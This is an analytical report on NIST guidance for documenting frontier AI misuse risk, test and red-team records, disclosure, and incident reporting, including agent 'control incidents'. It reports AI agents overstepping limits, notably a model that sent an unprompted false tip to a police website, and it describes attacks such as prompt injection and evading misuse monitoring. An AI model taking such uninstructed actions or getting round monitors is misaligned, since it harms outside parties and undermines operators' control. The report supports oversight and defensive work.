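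The Institute suggests allowing for this with a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk measured before release and the risk expected in the real world. If a developer estimates losses of $50 million before release but thinks real losses could reach $80 million, its margin is $30 million. The margin should be larger when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. The first draft defined the margin as the gap between the estimated risk and the organization's risk tolerance. A record using that definition would have shown that an estimate of $50 million left room for error under a tolerance of $100 million. The newer definition compares two estimates of risk, so the margin no longer shows how far the risk is from the tolerance.

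The only documentation item in Practice 5.3 is the developer's basis for deciding that it had adequately managed the risk, including that the risk was within its tolerance. The item does not mention the margin of safety, so including it is up to the developer. If the developer cannot adequately manage the risk, it decides whether to modify or delay the release.

### The file for the cyber example

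The table shows a possible file for the model that saves attackers 20% of the time they spend researching potential victims. The attackers use ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company, facts and dollar figures are invented.

| Practice | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Forecast | The proxy is our previous model, which gathers public information about companies but makes mistakes that a person must correct. We expect the new model to do this research alone. |
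| 1.2 Threat profile | Criminal groups research a company, send its staff deceptive emails, break in, lock its files and demand payment. The model could take over the research. We chose this profile from police and insurance reports and will review the list every three months. |
| 1.3 Risk assessment | These attacks cost $400 million a year. Research takes 20% of the groups' time even with existing tools, so attacks could rise by 25% and add $100 million. Harder targets could lower this figure, and new attackers could raise it. We predicted a 10% rise from our previous model and observed about 5%. |
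| 2.1 Criteria | Research on companies has many honest uses, so we will not block it. We will monitor accounts over time, because one request looks harmless but hundreds of similar ones may not. |
| 2.2 Plan | We will finish the monitoring system before release. If it catches fewer attackers than we need, we will limit access to verified customers. |
| 3.1 Security evidence | Testers we hired got into an employee's account but could not copy the weights. Theft would let attackers avoid our monitoring altogether. |
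| 3.2 Security measures | Two employees must now approve any access to the weights. We followed NIST's security controls for information systems. |
| 5.1 Safeguards | We require accounts, monitor usage and train the model to refuse openly criminal requests. In a trial, monitoring stopped about half of the simulated attackers. |
| 5.2 Deployment | Registered users can reach the model through our servers, and we keep the weights. We estimate the residual risk at $50 million a year. |
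| 5.3 Basis for release | Losses could reach $80 million if attackers learn to evade monitoring. We judge this to be within our tolerance, given the benefits to customers. |

### Could an outsider reconstruct the decision?

An outsider with this file could follow most of the reasoning. They could repeat the calculation, question the 20% figure, or argue that a trial with simulated attackers is weak evidence about real criminals. A year later, they could compare the forecast with what happened.

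A record limited to the 19 items would not show who approved the release, or when. None of them calls for the name or role of a decision-maker, and the only one of the 36 that mentions roles and responsibilities concerns incident response. The first draft had an item describing the internal and external experts who helped develop the threat profiles, but the second draft does not include it. A developer could add all of this, and the advice on public reports does include details of how the developer makes deployment decisions. However, none of the 19 items calls for recording staff objections or release options that managers rejected.

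The file also does not show how much risk would have been too much. The company states that $80 million a year is within its tolerance, but the documentation items do not specifically call for the tolerance itself. Another company could write the same about $800 million. The outsider would know each company's reasons but have no common limit for judging them.

NIST AI 800-1 advises developers to revise their planned safeguards when their risk tolerance changes, for example because they expect greater benefits from the model. If a developer loosens its criteria and overwrites the old plan, readers may not realize that stricter criteria existed. Outside evaluators might overlook the criteria altogether, because the document directs them particularly to the documentation under Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6, and the criteria are under Objective 2.

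A record's usefulness depends on how fully the developer writes each item, since a basis for release could be one sentence or a fifty-page argument. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that vague or high-level documentation can easily fail to achieve its purpose. It asked NIST to explain the reason for each item, because a record for internal use needs a different form from one for outsiders, and suggested that developers consult the documents' intended readers. An evaluator would probably ask for the calculation, the risk tolerance and the name of whoever approved the release.

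## What should a developer disclose about its tests, to whom, and what may it withhold?

The risk estimate in the ransomware example depends on how much of an attacker's research the model can do and how often monitoring stops an attacker. Objective 4 of NIST AI 800-1 covers the records behind such measurements, with three documentation items for capability tests and two for red-team exercises. Objective 7 covers which of a developer's records others can see.

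### The record of a capability test

Under Practice 4.1, a developer tests its model before release for the dangerous capabilities it identified earlier. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends keeping a list of the tasks used for each threat profile, with the results and a representative sample of the test data. Because the list is organized by threat profile, a reader can quickly see which ones the developer did not test.

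The developer should also describe each test "in enough detail to reproduce it". The Institute's examples include the prompts, the inference parameters (settings such as how much randomness the model uses in its answers), any evaluator models (AI systems that grade the answers), and how the developer collected and prepared the data. Evaluator models should be included because automated grading can add its own errors.

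Even with a complete description, an outsider may not be able to repeat the test, because they would also need the same version of the model. The Institute suggests testing models both with and without their safeguards, and few outsiders are likely to get a version without them.

The last item under Practice 4.1 is an analysis of how the test tasks relate to the model's capabilities and to the real risk, including the uncertainties. An appendix on measurement describes five possible relationships:

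- The test closely matches the harmful task, as in an authorized attempt to break into a real computer system.
- The test is a safe substitute that calls for the same abilities, such as work with a harmless biological agent instead of a dangerous one.
- The test covers one difficult step of a longer task.
- The test is a different task that experts believe takes similar skills.
- The test is much easier than the harmful task.

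Failure on an easy test can reassure a developer, because the model would probably fail a harder task too, but a pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The Institute applies this reasoning to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A model that can't solve puzzles that take experts a short time is unlikely to find real vulnerabilities that take experts much longer. But real software is larger and more complicated than the practice systems, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would attack it.

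This kind of reassurance was already scarce in chemistry and biology in January 2025, when the Institute noted that the best models often matched human experts on the easier tasks. A developer whose model passes these tasks has to run more realistic tests, which cost more and can be dangerous to describe in public.

### The record of a red-team exercise

Practice 4.2 covers attempts to get past the model's safeguards. For each exercise, the developer describes the risks it was meant to address, the goal set for the team, and the team's expertise, resources, access and time. The developer also summarizes the results at a high level, including how far the team succeeded and the team's own interpretation of the outcome.

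These details matter most when a red team fails. If three people spent a week on a task that a criminal group could spend a year on, the team's failure is weak evidence of safety. The Institute recommends comparing the team's resources with the attacker's and making up for any gap, for example by giving the team more access to the model or splitting a hard task into pieces. It also wants the team to know at least as much about the system as an attacker could, and the developer to state what the team did not know about the safeguards.

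The red team's view is a useful check on the developer. A developer might report that its red team failed to extract anything harmful, while the team thought it was close to succeeding when time ran out. But the developer writes the summary, so it controls how much of that disagreement readers see.

A "high-level summary" is a much looser standard than a reproducible method, probably because a full account of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. But a summary can also omit numbers that are safe to publish and that change its meaning. In the ransomware example, monitoring stopped "about half" of the simulated attackers, so the developer cut its estimate of added harm from $100 million a year to $50 million. If monitoring stopped four of eight attackers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84% (a 95% confidence interval). The remaining harm could then be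 anywhere from $16 million to $84 million a year, and the upper figure exceeds the $80 million that the company had allowed for. If monitoring stopped 400 of 800, which is also "about half", the same calculation would put the remaining harm within about $4 million of $50 million.

### What the appendices add

The Institute gives more detailed advice in notes headed "Transparency" in the two appendices on particular risks. It suggests that developers could include the chemical and biological details in their transparency reports or system cards.

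| Part of the testing | What a developer can report |
|---|---|
| Sets of questions and tasks | How it wrote the questions and checked their quality, how closely they reflect real work, and how the results compare with earlier evaluations |
| Experts' ratings of the model's answers | The experts' backgrounds and the rubric they used |
| Uplift studies | Sample size calculations and power analyses, the time allowed, how it selected participants, and how it kept the groups from sharing information |
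| Human experts doing the same tasks, for comparison | The experts' backgrounds, the time they had for each question, and any advice they got on prompting |
| Tools | Which tools and interfaces the model could use, and any limits on them |
| Realism | How it derived the tasks from real situations, and its assumptions about their difficulty |
| Combined results | The results, any conflicts between them, the remaining uncertainty, the number of runs and the inference parameters |

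A power analysis shows whether a study has enough participants to detect an effect. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task using only the internet, and the developer would worry if a model raised that share to 30%. By the usual conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

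Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The formula gives about 60 people per group. If a rise to 20% would be worrying, each group needs about 200. A study with 20 people in each group would probably miss either effect, so its finding of "no significant uplift" would be very weak evidence that the model provides none. Readers can only tell this if the developer reports the size of the study.

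The other details about uplift studies matter for similar reasons. Participants who have a few hours for a job that normally takes weeks may fail for lack of time, with or without a model. If participants without the model learn from those who have it, the measured difference shrinks. The Institute also recommends looking closely at the most successful participants, since a few of them could pose a serious risk even when the average improvement is small.

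Tools can change a result just as much. In pilot studies, the U.S. and U.K. AI Safety Institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics software. A test without such tools could understate what a user who has them would achieve.

Different tests of one model can also give conflicting results. A model might do poorly on a set of questions while experts find its free-form advice useful. The Institute suggests that developers report such conflicts and interpret them cautiously, because wrongly concluding that a dangerous capability is absent is worse than wrongly concluding that it is present. Without that advice, a developer could run several tests and publish only the most reassuring result.

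For cyber risks, the reporting advice centers on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or further training. The Institute suggests reporting ablation experiments, in which testers remove one aid at a time to see how much it contributed. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 hacking challenges with a debugger and carefully written prompts, but only 30 without the debugger. Readers can then see how much the score depends on the testers' effort, and that attackers with better tools might do better still.

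Developers can also record what each test cost to run. A model often scores higher when it gets more attempts at a problem or more computing time, so two scores obtained at very different costs aren't comparable. Readers can also use the cost to judge whether a real attacker would pay that much.

### The public report and the fuller version

Practice 7.1 has a single documentation item, a public transparency report. The Institute's recommendations for the practice describe its contents:

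- the methods and results of evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards, both before and after release
- the safeguards, and how they differ between the ways of distributing the model
- data used to build the model, where it bears on misuse, such as its sources and how the developer filtered it
- what companies that build on the model should do to manage the risk
- how the developer carries out risk assessments and makes decisions about development and release

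The report should also describe planned improvements to safety and security. The developer should update it regularly, for example with each major version, and can align it with existing public commitments, such as those companies made to the White House in 2023.

This goes well beyond the Generative AI Profile, which does not suggest publishing pre-release test results or the reasons for a release.

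Practice 7.2 covers fuller sharing, "as appropriate", with other developers, companies that deploy the model and others in the supply chain. The Institute recommends giving them at least as much detail as the documentation items describe. Read literally, this could let a company's partners, and even its competitors, see nearly all of its risk documentation, including the evidence about its security. The Institute also recommends sharing information about threat profiles with the public, so that developers can pool their knowledge and avoid repeating each other's work.

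One of the 36 items does not fit this recommendation. Under Practice 6.3, the developer summarizes possible weaknesses in its evaluations and risk management, along with any errors it has found in its disclosures, and the Institute marks this summary "for internal use". Readers of a published report would want to know about its errors, but no item calls for a public correction. The regular updates might include one.

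The only documentation item under Practice 7.2 is a summary of who receives information about risk management and what types of information they get. A reviewer could use it to check, for example, whether a cloud provider had seen the security test results. NIST does not list this summary among the contents of the public report, so the public may not know who has received more information. Practice 7.3 covers reports of actual misuse.

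### What a developer may hold back

NIST AI 800-1 recommends in Practice 7.1 that developers publish as much about their tests as they can without creating risks to public safety, and as much about their safeguards as they can without making the safeguards ineffective. It also recommends that they share information about data "when possible". Under Practice 7.2, developers should weigh the benefits of transparency against the danger of exposing sensitive information when they decide whom to inform and in how much detail. A footnote lists examples of information that may be unsuitable for wide sharing, including classified information and sensitive details that few people know.

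None of these passages mentions trade secrets. By contrast, the Generative AI Profile makes allowance for proprietary training methods, and Amironesei and Dunietz advise leaving proprietary information out of public documentation. A developer following Practice 7.1 closely would need a safety reason to withhold a test result, though it could probably describe many commercial details as sensitive.

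The chemical and biological appendix has the most concrete advice. The Institute recommends deciding case by case what to disclose, and gives examples of what may be useful to publish and what may be better shared only with a limited group.

| May be useful to publish | May suit only a limited group |
|---|---|
| The general framework for building threat scenarios | Detailed scenarios and threat profiles |
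| Broad categories of threat actors | Information about particular pathogens |
| The general approach to quantifying risk | Risk estimates for particular scenarios |
| The factors used to judge attackers' abilities and rank scenarios | New pathways to harm found during the assessment |
| How the developer chose and organized its experts | Details of how someone could obtain or use an agent |

Under this division, the public learns how the developer reasons but not what it concluded. A reader might know that the developer weighed the severity of an attack against the model's likely contribution, and that virologists took part, but not whether the developer thought the risk was high. The Institute includes even non-numerical estimates in the limited group, possibly because a ranking of scenarios would show attackers which approach looked most promising. An overall estimate for all chemical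 and biological scenarios would reveal less and still let the public ask whether the developer should accept the risk.

The Institute favours more openness about cyber risks. It suggests that developers share their full risk assessment, including the estimates, where possible. If that is too sensitive, they can publish the method, the data sources or the unanswered questions. Methods for estimating cyber risk are new, and publication lets security experts challenge the assumptions. The difference between the two appendices seems reasonable, since an estimate that ransomware could rise by 25% gives a criminal little help.

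Developers should also consider what someone could assemble from several disclosures, because details that seem harmless alone may be dangerous together. The Institute notes that export controls and the government's policy on dual-use research (legitimate research that someone could misuse) may also limit what a developer is allowed to communicate about chemical and biological tests, and to whom.

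The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security agreed that some of this information should go only to a limited group. It proposed cybersecurity standards for withheld information and wanted them to also cover any platform that organizations use to share it, because sharing concentrates sensitive material in places that hostile states, groups or individuals could target.

The Center also worried that some tests would create records that should not exist. Realistic laboratory tests give the most reliable evidence about a model, but a test with a dangerous pathogen could cause an accident or produce a protocol that others could misuse. The Institute observed that organizations typically prefer safe substitutes, but the Center wanted NIST to recommend outright against tests with dangerous pathogens. It thought developers might otherwise feel pressure to confirm a red team's dangerous findings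 by experiment. Demanding convincing evidence can therefore make testing riskier, which is a good reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence in this area.

### Who decides between scrutiny and secrecy

There are often reasons both to publish and to withhold the same details. For example, a prompt that lets a critic repeat a test may also let an attacker repeat it. Amironesei and Dunietz note that evaluation results in general can help both a company choosing a model and someone planning to abuse it. Publishing test questions online can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. The Institute suggests private test data for that reason.

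There is a better case for withholding the most dangerous biological details than for publishing them, because a developer can publish them later but can't withdraw them once others have copied them. The case for withholding is much weaker for the number of people in a study, the number of runs, the experts' backgrounds or the time a red team had. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, and a reader can hardly judge a test without them.

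The developer decides what to withhold in every case. The Institute suggests consulting the government about sensitive chemical and biological findings, but nobody has to approve the developer's decision. A company therefore has a motive to call an embarrassing result sensitive. None of the 36 items calls for the developer to list what it withheld or why, so a reader of the public report may be unable to tell a secret result from a test that never took place. The developer could easily make this clear by stating that it ran the test and showed the results to a government agency. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that statement.

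Outside evaluators could solve more of the problem. The Institute mentions government and non-government evaluators among the limited audiences for sensitive information. An evaluator could read the full record and publish only a judgment on whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. This works only if the developer shares everything relevant and cannot block a critical finding, and the documentation items do not guarantee either condition.

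The developer in the ransomware example could publish its estimate of $100 million, its assumption that research takes 20% of an attacker's time, and the number of simulated attackers in its trial. It could tell the companies that build on its model which patterns of use to watch for. It would keep secret the exact signals that trigger its monitoring, because criminals who knew them could avoid them. If it also withheld the number of simulated attackers, readers would have good reason to be suspicious.

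### Later guidance on benchmark results

On 30 January 2026, NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, a common type of test in which software runs a model through a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The draft's last part covers analyzing and reporting results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the U.S. AI Safety Institute was by then called, wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI systems, and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

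NIST has observed that reports of model performance often lack key details needed to judge whether the measurement is valid, and that many comparisons of models do not account for uncertainty.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes and discusses the draft's reporting advice. Practice 3.1 of the draft covers statistical uncertainty, which has two main sources. The model may answer the same question differently each time, and the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the sampling of questions alone gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so another model with 75 correct answers is not clearly better. NIST also warns in the draft that the statistics may leave out other influences, such as the format of the prompt.

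Under Practice 3.2, testers consider publishing the result for each question as well as the total. The draft also describes an emerging practice of releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test. Practice 3.3 covers qualified claims, which are statements about a model that go no further than the test supports.

NIST AI 800-1 calls for results, reproducible methods and a discussion of uncertainty. NIST AI 800-2 adds more precise advice on how to express that uncertainty and present the results. In NIST AI 800-3, NIST applied a statistical technique called a generalized linear mixed model to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. This technique can treat differences between questions as a separate source of variation. NIST found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

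The Princeton University researchers thought the draft should go further. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually focusing on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. Two agents could both score 70% even if one always failed the same 30% of tasks and the other failed unpredictably. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but it couldn't do the same with the second. Because the average score doesn't show this difference, the researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting how much results vary between runs, along with the worst outcomes and the severity of failures.

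They also supplied evidence for releasing transcripts. In a simulated customer service test, they used a language model to check the full transcripts against rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds, which would not have been visible in the final scores. They also found that some of the benchmark's official answers were wrong, so an agent that confidently gave the right answer could look overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

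Releasing transcripts of misuse tests would often be unwise, since a successful answer might itself be the dangerous information. Results for each question are easier to share. If a developer identified the questions only by number and topic, outsiders could still check the statistics and see whether failures clustered in one area. Judging the quality of the questions would still require evaluators with fuller access.

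NIST AI 800-2 also does not cover the tests that are hardest to report. It is a guide to automated benchmarks, while uplift studies involve people and much red-teaming depends on human ingenuity. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's guide to automated evaluations, also excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more on testing agents. A developer that wants NIST's advice on recording a red-team exercise still has to start with the two items under Practice 4.2.

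## Which incidents should be reported, to whom and in what form?

Some problems appear only after people start using a model, even if its developer tested it carefully. Three NIST documents advise organizations on reporting such problems. The Generative AI Profile covers events in which an AI system contributes to harm, whether or not anyone intended it, and NIST AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse. The third, which NIST issued with two security agencies in October 2026, covers AI agents that break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to.

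### Incidents in the Generative AI Profile

In Appendix A of the Profile, NIST uses an OECD definition of an AI incident. An incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
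- harm to property, communities or the environment

The harm from an incident can affect one person or build up over many small decisions, as when a system discriminates against a group even though no single decision looks wrong.

The definition requires some harm to occur, though, so it doesn't cover a case where a model gives someone instructions for making a poison and the person never uses them. MG-4.3-002 partly fills this gap by recommending that organizations record and track errors, near-misses and negative impacts. The Profile doesn't define a near-miss, so each organization decides how close to harm an event must come before staff record it.

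In GV-4.3-002, NIST suggests nine fields as the minimum contents of an incident report: a system ID, a title, the reporter, the system or source, "data reported", the date of the incident, a description, the impacts, and the stakeholders affected. "Data reported" may be a slip for "date reported", which would be more useful because readers could see how long after the incident the report was made.

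Suppose the insurance company's chatbot shows one customer another customer's medical claim. This probably counts as an incident, because it breaches privacy laws. The nine fields would record which system did it, what happened, when, and to whom. They don't include the cause, the severity, the date staff found out or the remedy, but the fields are only examples and the insurer could add others.

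Later reviews can supply some of the missing information. Under MG-4.2-002, the insurer would hold a post-mortem with the relevant AI actors to find the root cause, such as document-lookup software that never checked which customer was asking. Under GV-1.5-002 and MG-4.3-001, it would also hold an after-action review of its own response, including whether it told the right people. This might show that the customer's complaint sat in a general inbox for three weeks. Repairing the software wouldn't prevent a similar delay, so the insurer needs both reviews. Under MS-2.7-006, it would then measure how many of the resulting recommendations it had carried out.

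The advice on whom to tell is scattered across the Profile. GV-2.1-001 recommends procedures for informing AI actors and people whom an incident might affect, through channels such as the AI Incident Database or CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MG-2.3-001 calls for response plans that include contacts and a notification format for companies further down the supply chain. MG-2.4-003 recommends giving stakeholders a timeline for the fix. MG-4.3-003 calls for compliance with existing reporting laws, such as the breach rules under the U.S. health privacy law HIPAA, which would matter if the insurer sells health cover. NIST sets no deadlines of its own.

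The insurer would also document incidents involving other companies' data and systems (GV-6.2-002) and ask for contract terms that require suppliers to disclose serious incidents (GV-6.2-007). A supplier can often spot a pattern more easily, because a fault that looks like one strange answer to the insurer may have appeared at 50 other customers.

In July 2024, NIST noted that no formal channels existed for reporting and documenting AI incidents. Several public databases collected them, but each decided ad hoc what to include, and some selected incidents by the amount of media coverage. These databases can show that a kind of failure happens, but they are a poor guide to how often, since they may omit incidents that journalists didn't notice.

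### Reports of misuse under NIST AI 800-1

In Practice 6.2 of the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers make named parts of their organization responsible for responding to misuse, plan for plausible new kinds of misuse, and run drills if the level of risk justifies them. Developers should also plan how cases of misuse will affect their later decisions, especially when they can't reduce access to the model, as with published weights.

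Under Practice 7.3, the developer first defines which kinds of misuse it will report. It then collects verified reports in a standardized format and shares them with parties such as AI incident databases and other developers.

In the ransomware example, the monitoring system might flag an account that has asked about the finance staff of 300 companies. A sales firm could ask the same questions, so someone should verify the misuse before the developer accuses the account's owner of a crime. But criminals who lose one account can move to a rival's model the same day, and a report that arrives a month later will do the rival little good. The Institute leaves each developer to decide how to balance verification against speed.

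The examples of recipients under Practice 7.3 include no government agency. Elsewhere, the NIST AI 800-1 draft suggests working with law enforcement to track misuse, and it advises users and the public to report misuse to the police, incident databases or companies in the supply chain.

None of the nine documentation items under Practices 6.2 to 6.5 and 7.3 is a record of a particular incident. Eight describe policies, processes and terms, and the ninth is the internal list of weaknesses under Practice 6.3. The item for Practice 7.3 is a description of the reporting process, with an example of a type of incident and who would be told about it. A developer that had dealt with 100 cases of misuse could therefore have much the same documentation as one that had found none. The recommendation to collect verified reports does imply individual records, and the nine fields in the Generative AI Profile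 would be a reasonable starting point for them.

### Warnings from employees and the public

In Practice 6.3, the Institute recommends policies that protect and reward anyone who reports a model issue related to misuse, and a formal process for promptly handling concerns from employees, contractors and the public. It also recommends that developers tell their staff about identified problems, as appropriate.

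The Profile's advice on whistleblowers is narrower than Practice 6.3. GV-2.1-005 recommends protecting people who report a reasonable belief that the organization is breaking the law, has already harmed public safety, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to it. An engineer with an early suspicion that a safeguard is failing might not have such evidence. Practice 6.3 would protect the engineer's report as long as the problem could lead to misuse, and it also covers outsiders.

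If someone gets past a safeguard and causes harm, an investigator can use the developer's internal list of weaknesses to check whether it already knew about the weakness and for how long. This will make some companies hesitate to write the list, because a court could order them to hand it over in a lawsuit even if it is marked "for internal use."

### Outside researchers

Researchers outside the company find many flaws, but they often have to break the terms of service to do so. Practice 6.4 covers two public policies that would make this work safer for them. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how to report a flaw to the developer, how to share it with the public, and how the developer will respond. A researcher safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy.

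The safe harbor protects only researchers who follow the disclosure policy, so the extent of the protection depends on the policy's wording. If the policy forbids publishing without permission, a researcher who goes public after months of silence from the developer loses the safe harbor. The Institute does not recommend a deadline for the developer's reply or a date after which researchers may publish.

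In July 2026, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied agencies published a guide with more exact advice for software vendors. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), vendors should acknowledge a vulnerability report within a stated time, ideally two to three business days. They should allow testing of as much of their systems as possible, because attackers don't respect artificial limits. They should also handle these reports separately from customer support, and avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes.

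A researcher at the security company GitGuardian found CISA's cloud access keys in a public code repository and sent nine emails that went unanswered. CISA became aware of the leak on 15 May 2026, when a reporter asked about it. Help Net Security reports that the agency later admitted its reporting channels "were not well defined". An AI company with a generic support address could probably miss a warning in the same way.

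The safe-harbor language in the CISA guide assures researchers that their work is authorized under anti-hacking laws. The version in NIST AI 800-1 also covers account bans, which matter for AI because a researcher without an account often can't study the model at all. NIST AI 800-1 also suggests that developers give vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards and document how to get that access.

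Under Practice 6.5, the developer pays people for finding flaws and disclosing them under the same policy. The documentation item covers the terms of these bounties and how to submit a flaw. The Institute suggests borrowing from software vendors' bug bounty programs, but the terms would need some changes because a software bug can usually be reproduced every time, while a trick that defeats a model's safeguards may work on one attempt in ten. The terms should specify how often a trick has to work to earn a payment, or the developer and the researcher may well disagree about whether one is due.

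### Agents that act without instructions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The title uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it for AI, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISSI, the NIST unit behind the practices, wrote NIST AI 800-1 under an earlier name.

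The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, according to the National Law Review, though the practices can also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They introduced two terms:

- In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they exist to define the task or keep humans in charge.
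- An SI control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident is caused by the AI system, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's server. Control incidents can also fall outside computer security, and the agencies' examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized messages to outsiders.

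An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides text in a web page that tricks an agent into sending money (a prompt injection), the payment was instructed by the attacker, so it is not primarily a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga called this exclusion a blind spot.

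The exclusion makes sense for research, because a developer would fix an agent that ignores its limits differently from one that strangers can fool. The hidden text would also be deliberate misuse, which NIST AI 800-1 covers. The exclusion works less well for reporting, because staff who first notice a strange payment may not know whether anyone tricked the agent, and the company that lost the money needs to hear about it either way.

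The last three practices cover reports. The table combines accounts from the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Who should hear | What to share |
|---|---|
| Parties whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target | A notice, plus timelines and transcripts for their incident responders |
| Model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers | Lessons learned |
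| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever the law requires |
| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses, centered on what the agent did without approval and why |
| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

This partly supplies the reporting channel that NIST said in 2024 was missing. Two federal offices now invite developers to report control incidents, and developers can report near-misses as well. Reporting to either office is still voluntary, though some state laws impose reporting duties.

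As of November 2026, only federal civilian agencies were legally required to report cyber incidents to CISA, and a rule extending the requirement to critical infrastructure companies was awaiting White House approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA's new reporting form has questions on malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. An incident in which an AI agent exceeded its limits with no attacker involved would not fit those categories well.

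*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop in May 2026, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body. By this distinction, Practice 7.3 of NIST AI 800-1 is information sharing. The reports to CAISSI and the NSA have features of both, since they go to the government but are voluntary.

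A good report also depends on evidence. The agencies recommend keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct what the agent did, along with its recorded reasoning. Before restarting an agent, operators should document the decision and the risk they are accepting, and prepare an after-action report. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, advises companies to check these records against their privacy and data retention rules before an incident. It also suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that the company can keep the findings confidential. This is sensible advice for a company facing a lawsuit, but it could easily leave people outside the company with less detailed reports.

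### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also covered unintended actions on other real websites. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

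TechRadar dates the tip to 18 July and reports that it went undetected for 72 days. That puts the discovery on about 28 September, 11 days before the public report. The October practices came out a week after the report, so Anthropic could not have followed them, but the case is still a useful test of all three documents.

NIST AI 800-1 would not cover the tip, because nobody misused the model and a footnote excludes accidental harms from AI. But if an agent will send the police a false tip unprompted, a malicious user might get it to send thousands. Practice 6.3 covers issues that could lead to misuse, so a developer following the document could reasonably add the tip to its internal list of weaknesses.

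Under the Generative AI Profile, the tip is probably an error rather than an incident. An AI system sent it, but one message marked as spam is unlikely to have injured anyone or disrupted a police department. It would be an incident if detectives had questioned an innocent person because of it, or if agents had sent enough false tips to make the real ones hard to find. As an error, it would go into the log under MG-4.3-002. The Manage 4.3 outcome also includes communicating errors to affected communities, which is a fair basis for telling the police.

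If Anthropic treated the tip as an incident and used the Profile's nine fields, the report might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System ID | A number from the company's tracking software |
| Title | False tip sent to a police website |
| Reporter | The team that found it |
| System or source | Claude Haiku 4.5 and the software it was running in |
| Data (or date) reported | 28 September 2026, if staff filed the report on the day they found the tip |
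| Date of incident | 18 July 2026 |
| Description | The model sent a police website false information about an unsolved murder |
| Impacts | The tip ended up marked as spam, and we do not know of any further effect |
| Stakeholders affected | The Philadelphia police and anyone the tip could have implicated |

A police officer who read this would probably also ask what the model was supposed to be doing, why it sent the tip, and why nobody noticed for 72 days. None of the nine fields requires those answers, though a careful writer could put them in the description.

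The October practices fit the case better. The agencies list unauthorized communication with an outside party as an example of a control incident. Under the definition, a developer could argue that one piece of spam was not "significant", but the event might still be a near-miss, which the agencies also want reported.

The other word, "uninstructed", would not fit if staff told the model to fill in the form because they thought the site was a harmless copy. The model would have done as instructed, and the mistake would be theirs. TechRadar describes similar incidents at Anthropic, in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. In such cases, it is hard to say whether the agent broke a limit or the operator failed to set one. The answer determines how the incident is labelled,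 but the police would need the same notice either way.

If the tip was a control incident, Anthropic would, under the practices, notify the police and give them a timeline and a transcript. A voluntary report to CAISI and the NSA would focus on what the model did without approval and the explanation for it, and the public would get an account as early as feasible. The police officer would get answers to the first two questions, and the timeline would at least show the delay.

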